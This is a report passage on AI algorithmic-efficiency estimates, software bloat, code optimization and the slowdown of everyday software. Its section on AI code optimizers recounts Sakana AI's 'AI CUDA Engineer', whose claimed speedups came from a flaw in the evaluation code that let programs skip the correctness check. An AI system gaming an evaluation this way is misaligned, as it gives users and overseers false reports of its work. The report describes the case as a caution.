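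The conclusion that most of the gain depended on scale is more reliable, and may even understate that dependence. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that put this gain at 7-fold with 10²² operations and another that put it at 20-fold with 10²⁰. Their estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with scale.

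### Why the same history can look faster or slower than hardware

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 20, while Moore's law gives a factor of 32 over the same period. At the scale of 2023's notable models, algorithms contributed far more than Moore's law. A university group with a few GPUs and a company with a data centre have therefore seen quite different rates of algorithmic progress, even with the same published methods.

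Sherry and Thompson similarly found that algorithms improved faster than hardware more often on large problems. But the size of a list to be sorted depends on the user's needs, whereas AI developers made their own problem larger by increasing the computation used for notable models about fourfold each year. Much of what looked like steady invention may have been a few inventions becoming more valuable as computing budgets grew.

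The rate also depends on which older model is the reference. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last, the efficiency gain over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, faster than the 49% a year for AI chips. Their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, on Gundlach and colleagues' assumption. Both calculations are correct, so a forecaster who measures progress against an obsolete design could keep recording exponential growth long after researchers had stopped finding better methods.

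*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how this can distort forecasts. Analysts usually assume that capability equals algorithm quality times computation, A × T, and estimate A by dividing capability by T. But suppose capability is really T times the smaller of A and T. As long as A is larger, capability is T², so the estimate of A equals T and rises with computation. Analysts would then report rapid algorithmic progress even if algorithms had not improved, and this apparent progress would stop as soon as computation stopped growing.

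Real progress is less extreme, but many forecasts treat the factors as independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual gains of 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms, and rounds the result down to about 10. The product may describe recent years well enough, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if investment levelled off, because part of the algorithmic gain would disappear along with the gain from investment. This matters a great deal for forecasting models in which AI accelerates its own research without more hardware.

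Experiments at a fixed, small scale avoid most of this problem. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach analysed a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The entries imply that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. That is only slightly faster than the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar, which is 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, and some of the competitors' tricks probably work only on models of that size.

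Operation counts omit implementation efficiency, including time wasted by bloat in machine-learning libraries. Gundlach estimated the gain from better implementation using the cost of training the largest GPT-2, which fell from $43,000–$50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. Hardware became about ten times cheaper per operation, and the later run used about a third as many operations. That leaves a gain of a little over twofold from better use of the chips, but the records are so poor that the true gain could be negligible or several times larger. Some of these improvements matter beyond the money they save, because they let developers train models that would otherwise not fit in memory or would take too long.

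### Better data and estimates for the newest models

Developers have also improved the text they train models on, and estimates of "algorithmic" progress usually include this. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) separates the effects of data and model design by training small models on combinations of seven public designs and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7, measured on a set of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

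Together they produced only about a 15-fold saving, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate savings. This resembles the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between components. The result also depends on the tests, because developers of the newer collections select text that helps models answer similar questions. Careful selection may matter less for large models, which need far more text and have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

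These experiments cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Companies publish little about the computation they use for these stages, so estimates for the newest models rely heavily on judgement. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess was that efficiency rises about 10 times a year across all stages, and he gave an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times.

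*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the models that set new lows for the training computation used to reach a given capability, and finds that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Such trend lines often rest on very few models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times.

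| Estimate of training efficiency | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss, at the scale of notable models | 2.1× |
| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | Loss, model size and data | 1.6× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, 2019–2025 | Test scores of small models | 1.6× |
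| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | Capability, all stages of training | 10× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Capability that another model has already reached | 16–60× |

The highest estimates of efficiency gains describe catching up with existing models, which is easier than building more capable ones. A developer can train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training computation. Distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency because the usual accounting leaves out the computation used to train the larger model.

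Ho himself finds it hard to explain an efficiency gain of 10 times a year by better algorithms alone. At that rate, efficiency would have grown about a million times between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and scale dependence both contributed. Models improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation, which scale dependence can't easily explain, so better data probably contributed more that year.

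The lower estimates better show what new ideas achieve at a fixed scale, and they are close to the hardware rate. The higher ones are more useful for judging how soon a competitor can reproduce last year's best model. Neither gives a reliable rate for the most advanced models with computation held constant, which forecasters want most.

### The price of a fixed score

After a company trains a model, it pays for more computation each time someone uses it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the five- to tenfold annual fall in benchmark prices mentioned earlier, which their study had found. They multiplied the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that each model read and wrote during a test by the lowest price available at the time. They then estimated how fast the price fell between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score.

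On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. Some of that could have come from companies cutting their profit margins, so the researchers repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Anyone may download and run these, so competition should keep prices close to costs. For these models, the price fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. The researchers divided this by the improvement in hardware and attributed the remaining factor of 3.2 to algorithms in a broad sense, including better data and distillation. For a set of competition mathematics problems, the remaining factor was 3.3.

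The hardware adjustment contains a small error that hardly affects the conclusion. The researchers divided by 1.43 because they read Rahman's figure as a 30% annual fall in costs, but Rahman found a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 would give 3.5 for the science questions, and dividing by Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 would give 3.1. It is reasonable to attribute a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 a year to hardware and 3 to algorithms for this period.

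The selection of models matters more, because these figures cover only models that were cheaper or better than earlier ones. When all open-weight models are included, the price for a given score on the science questions fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and adjusting for hardware left no algorithmic gain. Customers who kept switching to the best offer could therefore get the threefold gain, but it does not describe the average model. Prices also fell faster at higher scores, by a factor of 31 a year for the models with the highest scores on the science questions and 1.7 for those with the lowest.

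Developers achieve part of the saving in running models by using more computation in training. They can train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if they only wanted a good model, because a small model takes less computation to run. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each tenfold reduction in the computation needed to run a model requires roughly 10 to 100 times more training computation. This is worthwhile for a model with hundreds of millions of users, but the extra training offsets part of the saving.

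### Why total computation and energy use kept rising

Developers used these gains to build larger models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If people had wanted only the AI of 2020, the gains would have made it extremely cheap and cut its energy use. Economists call it a rebound when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, and a large enough rebound raises total consumption.

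While the price of a fixed score was falling, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on each test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Both can happen at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much. About half of the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending per test, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

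Training followed the same pattern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training computation grew fivefold a year while efficiency improved 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending was growing 4 times a year. If chips also deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, the number of operations Anthropic can buy grows 6 times a year. Better algorithms make those operations more useful but don't reduce their number.

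*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year from 2012 to 2026. To keep the energy for a training run constant, the energy efficiency of chips would have had to grow at the same rate, but it grew much more slowly. The energy needed to train a leading model is now approaching that used by medium-sized cities. Stargate, a data-centre venture involving OpenAI, announced a target of 10 gigawatts by 2029, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

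It is hard to say how much of this growth resulted from efficiency gains. Investors expected better models to be valuable and might have paid for larger ones even without those gains. But improvements that help more at larger scale gave them another reason to do so, because a Transformer gains more from extra computation than an LSTM does. A developer limited to LSTMs would have gained less from larger data centres and would probably have built fewer of them.

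## How software bloat uses up faster hardware

A larger AI model usually gives users better answers in return for the extra computation, but Niklaus Wirth thought users got very little in return from most other software. In *A Plea for Lean Software*, Wirth (1995) recalled that about 25 years earlier an interactive text editor needed only 8,000 bytes of storage, and a compiler had to fit into 32 kilobytes. By 1995, program editors needed 100 times as much storage, and compilers took megabytes. He denied that this growth had made software faster, and thought the software would be "utterly unusable" if hardware had not become a thousand times faster in the meantime.

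The essay gave Wirth's law its name, but Wirth credited the saying to Martin Reiser, who had written a book about one of Wirth's systems. Wirth quoted it with some humour alongside a similar law, that software expands to fill the available memory, and remarked that nobody could prove or refute such laws.

His figures don't show that software slowed down faster than hardware sped up. A program that grows a hundredfold in 25 years grows about 20% a year, while the Intel processors he cited became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, or about 47% a year. He also gave sizes but no running times, and a program may contain much code that it seldom runs, so the essay is good evidence that programs grew but not that they became slower.

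Wirth's account of the causes has held up better. Vendors accept almost any feature users ask for and ship every feature to everyone, so each customer pays for all of them and uses very few. Faster processors hide the inefficiency. He thought time pressure was probably the most important cause. The first design of a complicated program is nearly always clumsy, and simplifying it takes thought that nobody rewards, so programmers patch it instead. Lanier made the same complaint about deadlines five years later. Wirth also suspected a commercial motive, since a customer who pays in advance for support provides steadier income than one who has mastered the product.

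Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht built Oberon between 1986 and 1989 to show that software did not have to grow. It was a complete system for workstations, with windows, networking, a compiler, and editors for text and graphics. The core, including an editor and the compiler, took less than 200 kilobytes. Much of the saving came from reuse. The mail program, for example, used the system's ordinary text editing and added only the commands for sending, receiving and deleting messages. Oberon loaded each module when it was first needed and never kept two copies in memory.

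Oberon shows that two excellent programmers could write a useful system in about five person-years if they could choose what to leave out. They started from bare hardware and designed their own programming language, so they had no old programs to support. They also left icons and pictures out of the basic system. Wirth considered these cute but inessential, though many people would never have used a computer without them. Some of what he counted as fat was therefore useful to other people.

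### Interpreters and layers

Much of the waste in modern programs comes from features that make programming easier. When a Python program adds two numbers, the interpreter has to check each number's type, look up how to add them, and create an object to hold the result. The addition itself is a small part of the work. A C compiler determines the types before the program runs, so the addition can take just an instruction or two.

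PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) found that plain C multiplied matrices 237 times faster than standard Python. PyPy, an alternative system for running Python programs, translates the most frequently run parts of a program into machine instructions while the program is running. This made the multiplication 63 times faster, so programmers could get a large part of the gain without leaving Python.

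Java systems also compile code as it runs. Algorithmica's *Programming Languages* reports that Java was 63 times faster than Python on the same kind of loop, but in Leiserson's lecture it was only 9 times faster. Ratios like these vary with the size of the matrices, because fetching data from memory takes equally long in every language. They are also a poor guide to the speed of programs that mostly wait for a network or a disk. PyPy's developers called matrix multiplication a problem that Python is "completely unsuited for" and expected it to exaggerate the difference.

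The way programmers organize their code can slow a program even more than their choice of language. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a Java program that wrapped every number in an object and called several methods for each step of the calculation. It took almost five hours to multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, or about 8,358 processor cycles for each operation visible in the source code. Leiserson's plain Python program did 64 times as many multiplications in about six hours, though on a newer machine.

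Inefficiencies multiply across layers of software, so many layers can make a program much slower. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a summary of the 2020 article by Leiserson and colleagues, gives the example of a developer who needs a program to recognize a spoken "yes" or "no". The developer takes a program that recognizes many words and restricts it to those two instead of writing a new one. Suppose that reusing general code like this is 80% as efficient as a custom solution. Twenty layers of such reuse leave just over 1% of the original efficiency, making the program nearly 90 times slower.

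The 80% and the twenty layers are illustrative numbers, but they help explain why the waste persists. Each programmer is responsible for one layer, and completely rewriting it would make the program only 25% faster. That is seldom worth months of work, even if the layers together waste nearly all of the machine's computing power.

### Memory overhead in large Java programs

According to IBM Developer, storing a whole number as a Java object typically takes four times as much memory as storing the number alone. The extra memory holds a header, which Java uses to keep track of the object.

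*The Causes of Bloat, The Limits of Health* (Mitchell and Sevitsky, 2007) measured such overhead at IBM by examining snapshots of everything a running program held in memory. Its simplest example is a list containing one two-character string. The list takes 72 bytes, of which the characters take 4. Headers take 40 bytes, and pointers, which record where other objects are, take 16. Half of the pointers are empty. The string uses the remaining 12 bytes for bookkeeping, such as its length. A hash table, a structure for looking up items quickly, takes 364 bytes to hold three such strings, which contain 12 bytes of text.

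Longer strings would make these proportions much less extreme. But Mitchell and Sevitsky found that some designs stay wasteful however much data they hold. If a program keeps millions of tiny objects in linked lists, each object needs its own header and list entry, so the overhead grows as fast as the data. They calculated that in one such design, data could never fill more than 10% of memory. In a real application they studied, the limit was 17%, and the overhead of its collections (lists, tables and so on) took up 74% of its memory. They had also seen Java servers that needed a gigabyte of memory to support a few thousand users, or several hundred kilobytes per user.

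Java programs varied in how much memory they wasted. In antlr, a tool that developers use to process structured text, 70% of memory held basic data such as numbers and characters within the stored items. In javac, a compiler, the share was 20%. Java made it easy to waste memory, but much of the waste depended on the choice of data structures.

Memory overhead also slows programs down. Java's garbage collector periodically searches memory for objects the program no longer needs, and extra objects make this take longer. UC Irvine's *Memory Bloat in the Real World* describes a database-style query that used a standard Java hash table to group its results. Garbage collection took 47% of the running time. Eliminating it entirely would have made the query almost twice as fast, a far smaller gain than the memory figures might suggest.

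### Code that nobody runs

Programmers usually import packages of other people's code, called dependencies, and these packages import others. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), which Bert Hubert wrote in memory of Wirth, describes a program for sharing pictures that had 1,600 dependencies, apparently containing over 4 million lines of code. Another came as a 311-megabyte file called an image, which can include most of an operating system along with the program.

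Hubert wrote a picture-sharing program, Trifecta, in about 1,600 new lines of code plus around five important dependencies. It handles user accounts, lost passwords and posts that expire. He admitted that the 311-megabyte program looked better and had somewhat more features, "but not 308MB worth of them". Like Oberon, Trifecta shows that a small program is possible when one person chooses the features. Hubert also warned against replacing good existing packages, which may well be more secure than anything a programmer could write instead.

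Developers often import a package with hundreds of functions to use just one. In 2021, César Soto-Valero and colleagues analysed 9,639 Java packages on Maven Central, the main public collection, and found that in 75% of dependency relationships, the package used none of the imported code. Most of the unused code arrived indirectly, as dependencies of dependencies. The researchers proposed removing some of it from well-known projects, and developers accepted 18 of the 21 proposals they answered, which suggests that they had overlooked the code rather than needed it.

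General frameworks contain unused code for a different reason. A desktop application built with Electron includes the software behind the Chrome browser, even if the application needs few of the browser's features. Using a hypothetical application that opens a garage door as his example, Hubert estimated that a typical Electron application has at least 50 million lines of code, counting dependencies.

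Machine-learning frameworks have the same problem on a larger scale. They include routines for many kinds of network and many generations of GPU, but a given user has one kind of GPU and runs only a small selection of the routines. Huaifeng Zhang and Ahmed Ali-Eldin published a tool in 2025 that finds the code a particular job uses and removes the rest. Across four popular frameworks, it cut file size by up to 55% and running time by up to 45%. A tool that uses test runs to identify unnecessary code may also delete code that a rare input needs, so the smaller program needs thorough testing.

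Unused code mostly wastes storage and memory and makes a program slower to start. Once the program is running, millions of lines that never run may not slow it down at all. A program's size in lines or megabytes is therefore a poor guide to how much processor speed has been lost.

### Where a factor of 60,000 comes from

In the 2020 article, Leiserson and his colleagues reported a slightly larger speedup than his 53,000-fold one. They cut the time for the same matrix multiplication from about seven hours to 0.4 seconds, a factor of 62,806. The table groups the changes into four steps, and the last column gives each step's share of the total speedup, measured in logarithms.

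| Change | Gain from this step | Total gain so far | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the Python program in C | 47× | 47× | 35% |
| Dividing the loops among 18 cores | 7.8× | 366× | 19% |
| Reorganizing the work to suit the memory | 18× | 6,727× | 26% |
| Using vector instructions | 9.3× | 62,806× | 20% |

Changing the language accounts for about a third of the total, because C avoids the interpreter's checks and temporary objects.

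Eighteen cores made the program only 7.8 times faster, probably because they spent much of their time waiting for the same memory. In the lecture, Leiserson first rearranged the loops to use memory better, and the 18 cores then made the program almost 18 times faster. Each step's speedup in the table therefore depends partly on the order of the steps.

Memory matters so much because a processor reads far faster from its cache, the small memory beside it, than from main memory. Schardl (2024), in *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk*, gives delays of about 2 nanoseconds for the nearest cache and 50 for main memory. The multiplication has three nested loops, and all six ways of ordering them give the same answer. The fastest order took 178 seconds and the slowest took 3,057. The data the processor needed was missing from the cache 1% of the time in the fastest order and 15.4% of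 the time in the slowest.

Dividing the matrices into blocks helps further because the program can reuse each number while it is still in the cache. To compute one row of the answer, which has 4,096 entries, the program must read one row of the first matrix and all of the second, which takes about 16.8 million memory accesses. A 64 by 64 block also has 4,096 entries, but it needs only 64 rows of one matrix and 64 columns of the other, or about 528,000 accesses, roughly 1/32 as many. Schardl had to find the best block size by experiment. With a simple version of the method, 4 by 4 blocks took 6.7 seconds, 32 by 32 blocks took 1.7 seconds, and larger blocks were slower than 32 by 32.

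Vector instructions perform the same operation on several numbers at once. On the machine in the lecture, one instruction could multiply four pairs of numbers and add the products to four running totals. The gain in the table is more than fourfold partly because the instruction combines multiplication and addition, and probably also because the hand-written version moved less data.

Very few programs could gain anything like 60,000-fold. The matrix multiplication repeats one simple operation 69 billion times on numbers laid out in a regular grid, so programmers can focus on a few lines of code. A word processor or an accounting system does thousands of different things, often has to finish one before starting the next, and keeps its data in scattered places. Even a program that spends half its time multiplying matrices would run slightly less than twice as fast if that part became 60,000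 times faster.

The starting point is also unrealistic, because a Python programmer who needs to multiply matrices would normally call NumPy, a library whose heavy calculations run in compiled code. In PyPy's test, NumPy was 2,992 times faster than ordinary Python loops. The programmer still writes Python but benefits from tuning that specialists have already done. Layers of software can therefore save computation too, when the layer underneath is well made.

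### Why compilers recover so little

Compilers can remove some of this waste automatically, but their optimizations may improve much more slowly than hardware. In the late 1990s, Todd Proebsting, a computer scientist who worked on compilers, made a pessimistic estimate that these optimizations speed up programs by about 4% a year, at a time when processors were improving by more than 50% a year. He assumed that a compiler's optimization settings make a typical program about four times faster and that researchers had been working on such optimizations for about 36 years, which works out to one doubling every 18 years.

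The assumed fourfold gain fits the matrix example reasonably well, where optimization settings gave a 3.25-fold speedup. The most aggressive setting was no better than the one below it. But Proebsting's law, as people came to call it, is a rough calculation and omits one of the main benefits of compiler research. Better compilers let programmers use convenient languages that would otherwise be too slow. Gains of this kind, such as PyPy's 63-fold speedup, would not show up in a test that only turns a C compiler's optimizations on and off.

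Even so, good compilers can miss large speedups. In *Optimizing matrix multiplication*, a straightforward C program compiled at a high optimization setting took 480 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. A tuned library took 2.6 seconds, about 190 times faster. The settings even let the compiler reorder arithmetic in ways that can slightly change the rounding, which compilers normally have to avoid.

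Part of the reason is that a compiler must produce a program that behaves correctly for every possible input, even if the programmer knows that some never occur. A compiler also usually can't rearrange the data in memory, because other code may depend on the existing layout. It can hardly ever replace an algorithm, because it has only the steps that someone wrote, with no description of what the program is for.

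In *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, Schardl (2023) measured this effect on a newer 48-core server. The program already divided its work into blocks and ran in parallel. Letting the compiler add vector instructions made the program 1.2 times faster, and forcing the compiler to use the widest ones made it 1.3 times faster. A version that Schardl vectorized by hand was 21 times faster. It kept part of the answer in the processor's registers, the few storage locations faster than the cache, and copied its inputs into small buffers in the order it would read them.

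It was reasonable for the compiler to avoid the widest instructions, because many Intel processors lowered their clock speed when running them, which also slowed any other code on the same core. A programmer who knows that the program will only multiply matrices can accept that slowdown, but a compiler can't determine from a few loops what else the program will run.

Experts also guess wrong about which program will be faster. Schardl described a more elaborate version that fetched data from the cache half as often but took 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052. It spent its time rearranging numbers inside the processor, which only one part of the chip could do. Schardl thought this version might be faster on the next generation of processors, where a second part could also do the rearranging. The fastest program on one machine may not be the fastest on its successor, so some of this work needs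 repeating every few years.

### Removing waste by hand

Programmers usually start speeding up an existing program by profiling it, which means measuring how much time it spends in each part. Without a profile, they may spend weeks improving code that takes 2% of the running time. Other tools detect particular kinds of waste. A talk abstract from Microsoft describes one for large Java applications that finds loops that build an identical data structure on every pass. Building the structure once, outside the loop, reduced running time by as much as 82%, a more than fivefold speedup.

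*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* gives a programmer's examples of how much waste software can contain. As a student, the programmer simulated chemical reactions in Python. A professor recommended booking time on a supercomputer, but the student spent three days rewriting the program in C instead. The new version was about 100 times faster and produced the results on a laptop in an hour. Later, a similar rewrite cut the time for a company's product recommendations from about a second to less than 10 milliseconds, a delay too short for customers to notice.

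The largest gains in these stories came from improving the method as well as the implementation. A routine for learning translations checked each of 900 million pairs of French and English words against 100,000 sentences, which took about 90 trillion steps. Most pairs never occur together, so a version that counted only the pairs that appeared in the sentences needed about 10 million steps. These stories are one programmer's most memorable successes, meant to build intuition and not to serve as a survey. But the translation routine came from a popular library, where one might expect someone to have already noticed the inefficiency.

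Software companies often have too little reason to look for ways to make their programs faster. Three days of programming is easy to justify if it avoids the need for a supercomputer, but not if it saves each user only a second a week. Large companies that run their own data centres benefit directly from small improvements, as Thompson points out in MIT CSAIL's article. The maker of a desktop program, by contrast, pays for its programmers' time while its customers pay for the faster computers. A company can therefore produce bloated software simply by weighing its own costs, even without the poor engineering standards that Wirth blamed.

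Timing programs correctly is harder than it sounds. In Leiserson's lecture, the best hand-tuned program took 0.39 seconds, slightly less than the 0.41 seconds for Intel's professional library. Schardl later noticed that each test had run the multiplication only once, and the first run is slower than later ones. When the program repeated the multiplication, Intel's library took about 0.30 seconds and was clearly faster.

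### AI systems that optimize code

AI systems could make more software worth optimizing, because they reduce the labour needed to try many versions of a program. The work suits them well because a computer can time each version and compare its output with the original's. The system can then keep a faster version that gives the same output and try to improve it further.

Researchers released several benchmarks in 2025 that test whether AI can make software faster. KernelBench contains 250 tasks in which a model must write a faster replacement for calculations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. At its release, the best models produced a correct program that was at least as fast as PyTorch's in fewer than 20% of cases. GSO contains 102 tasks that use whole codebases, and it compares the AI's result with a speedup that an expert developer achieved. The first AI agents tested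 succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. Models have since become much better at programming, so these scores no longer show what AI can do, but they suggest that improving an unfamiliar codebase was harder than rewriting a short calculation.

Some reported speedups turned out to be false when people checked them. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had made common GPU calculations 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found that one program, reported to be about 150 times faster than the original, was actually three times slower. The company acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs skip the check for correct answers. An optimizer that tries thousands of variants will tend to find any such flaw, because programs that skip the work run faster than programs that do it.

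In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported results for AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and tests them. These results are more trustworthy because Google used them in its own operations. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which by then had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important matrix multiplication routine used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1% because the routine was only a small part of the work.

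A system that optimizes a program needs a reliable test of what the program should do, and most ordinary applications don't have one complete enough to show which of their millions of lines are unnecessary. AI may also add to the waste, partly by duplicating code already in the program.

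## Whether everyday software has become slower

A program can waste most of a computer's power and still finish sooner than its predecessor did, if the new computer is fast enough. But if Wirth's law is true, new programs on new machines are slower than old programs on old ones. Researchers can test this by timing each generation of software on the hardware of its day, which shows how long users waited. They can also time several versions on one machine and compare the yearly slowdown with the yearly gain in hardware speed.

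In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, Larus (2008) tried to work out for Microsoft where the benefit of thirty years of faster processors had gone. He concluded that nobody had systematically measured how much of it new features, languages and security had each used up, and he could offer only hypotheses.

### The delay between a keypress and the screen

The programmer Dan Luu (2017) felt that his computers responded more slowly than the ones he had used as a child, but he distrusted the feeling. To check, he carried a high-speed camera for a few months and filmed the machines he came across. He measured the time from when a key started to move until the character had fully appeared in a terminal (a plain text window), and rounded the results to the nearest 10 milliseconds (ms).

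| Machine | Year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 ms |
| Custom gaming PC, display refreshing 165 times a second | 2014 | 50 ms |
| Commodore PET | 1977 | 60 ms |
| iMac G4 | 2002 | 70 ms |
| The same gaming PC, 60 refreshes a second | 2014 | 80 ms |
| The same gaming PC, 24 refreshes a second | 2014 | 140 ms |
| NeXT Cube | 1988 | 150 ms |
| ThinkPad X1 Carbon with Windows | 2016 | 150 ms |
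| PowerSpec desktop with Windows | 2017 | 200 ms |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 300 ms |

The PowerSpec's processor ran at about 4,000 times the clock rate of the Apple's, but a typed character took almost seven times as long to appear on the PowerSpec. A packet of data can travel from New York to Tokyo, then London, and back to New York in 190 ms.

Two expensive workstations of the 1980s were as slow as modern machines or slower, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. Luu tested whatever machines he could find, not a representative sample. But his results show that after forty years of faster processors, the ordinary computer responded no faster than a good home computer of the early 1980s.

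Some of the delay comes from hardware. Luu calculated that the Apple's keyboard circuit took less than 9 ms to register a key, while a typical modern keyboard, which checks its keys less often, takes 18 to 30 ms. According to PC Gamer's *The latency problem*, the median keyboard today adds as much delay as a fast 1970s machine had in total between a keypress and the result appearing on screen.

Much of the remaining delay comes from waiting for the display. When Luu raised the gaming PC's refresh rate from 24 to 165 times a second, the delay fell by 90 ms. A new character waits half a refresh interval on average, so the shorter interval explains only about 18 ms of the improvement. He inferred that the system held roughly two finished images in a queue before showing them. He estimated that an infinitely fast display would have cut the delay to about 36 ms.

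A former Apple engineer gave Luu a similar account of the iPhone. A touch passes through several programs before the screen changes, and it may have to wait at each handoff. The computation takes only a few milliseconds, so a processor twice as fast would barely help. Kurzweil was partly right to blame such delays on users' demand for new functions, since the handoffs let many programs share one screen safely.

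People disagree about whether this lag matters. The Mac Observer remarked that few people notice it. Luu answers this kind of argument by saying that people can perceive delays of 2 ms in very simple tasks. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* puts the threshold for noticing lag while typing below about 100 ms for many users, and several recent machines in the table exceed 100 ms.

Apple made nearly all the quickest phones and tablets in Luu's tests of scrolling, and the newest iPad Pro responded about as fast as the old home computers. Apple achieved this through more engineering rather than by simplifying the system. It made the screen and touch sensor refresh more often and removed unnecessary queues.

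### Seven years of Linux on one server

Keypress delays depend on the keyboard and screen as well as the software. Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues avoided this problem in *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations* (2019) by running 36 versions of Linux, released over seven years, on the same Intel server. They timed 13 operations of the kernel, the part of the operating system that carries out other programs' requests, such as to read a file, send a message or start a new task. They repeated each measurement 10,000 times.

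Three-quarters of the operations were slower in the newest version than in the oldest. Many were slower by 50% or more, and some took about twice as long. An operation whose time doubles in seven years takes about 10% longer each year. Ordinary desktop systems have recently improved by 10.5% a year, so a slowdown of that size would cancel almost all of the improvement.

The average hides an abrupt change, though. Small Datum's *Linux syscall performance regressions explained* (2019) points out that most operations got faster up to version 4.0, midway through the period, and slower from version 4.7 onwards, mainly because of security changes.

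Ren and colleagues traced the major slowdowns to 11 changes: four for security, four for new features, and three in how the kernel was configured. The security changes that slowed the kernel most dealt with Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws made public in 2018. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it has determined whether they should run. If they should not have run, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and an attacker can use them to work out secret data.

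The fix for Meltdown gives the kernel a separate map of memory from the one ordinary programs use. Switching between a program and the kernel used to take under 100 processor cycles and now takes at least 400 to 500. This slowed the tests by 22% on average, and receiving a message by 63%. It would be unfair to blame programmers for this, because earlier processors gained some of their speed by guessing ahead in ways that turned out to be unsafe, and making them safe in software meant losing part of that speed.

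Other slowdowns were avoidable. The Spectre fix adds about 30 cycles to every jump whose destination the program works out as it runs. It caused a 68% slowdown in the operation that checks which network connections have data waiting, which makes 31 such jumps. Ren and colleagues rewrote the busiest jumps to check for the usual destinations first, which reduced the slowdown to 5.7% with the same protection. A feature that tracks how much memory each group of programs uses stayed unoptimized for six and a half years. A timekeeping option left on by mistake slowed the tests by an average of 50% and stayed on through five versions, for more than 11 months.

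How much users notice depends on how much their programs use the kernel. Redis, a database, spent 41% of its processor time in the kernel in one test, and turning off all 11 changes made it up to 56% faster. Spark, a system for analysing large data sets, spent 3%, so doubling the kernel's time would have added only 3% to its running time. Users can turn off eight of the changes in the settings, but they would lose some security.

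Ren and colleagues tested Ubuntu, a popular free version of Linux, on Intel processors. Companies that buy a commercial version may get better performance. *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019), a review of the study, highlights its finding that Red Hat and Suse normally spend 6 to 18 months tuning a kernel before releasing it to business customers.

### Microsoft Office and a doubtful witness

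The most quoted evidence for Wirth's law is a comparison of Microsoft Office versions that Randall Kennedy published in the magazine InfoWorld in April 2008. He wrote that Office 2007 on a typical 2007 computer ran a task at half the speed of Office 2000 on a typical 2000 computer. This is the comparison needed to test Wirth's law. The formula from the start of the report gives an estimate of the overhead, which is that Office 2007 needed 2h times as much computing work for the task if the 2007 computer was h times faster.

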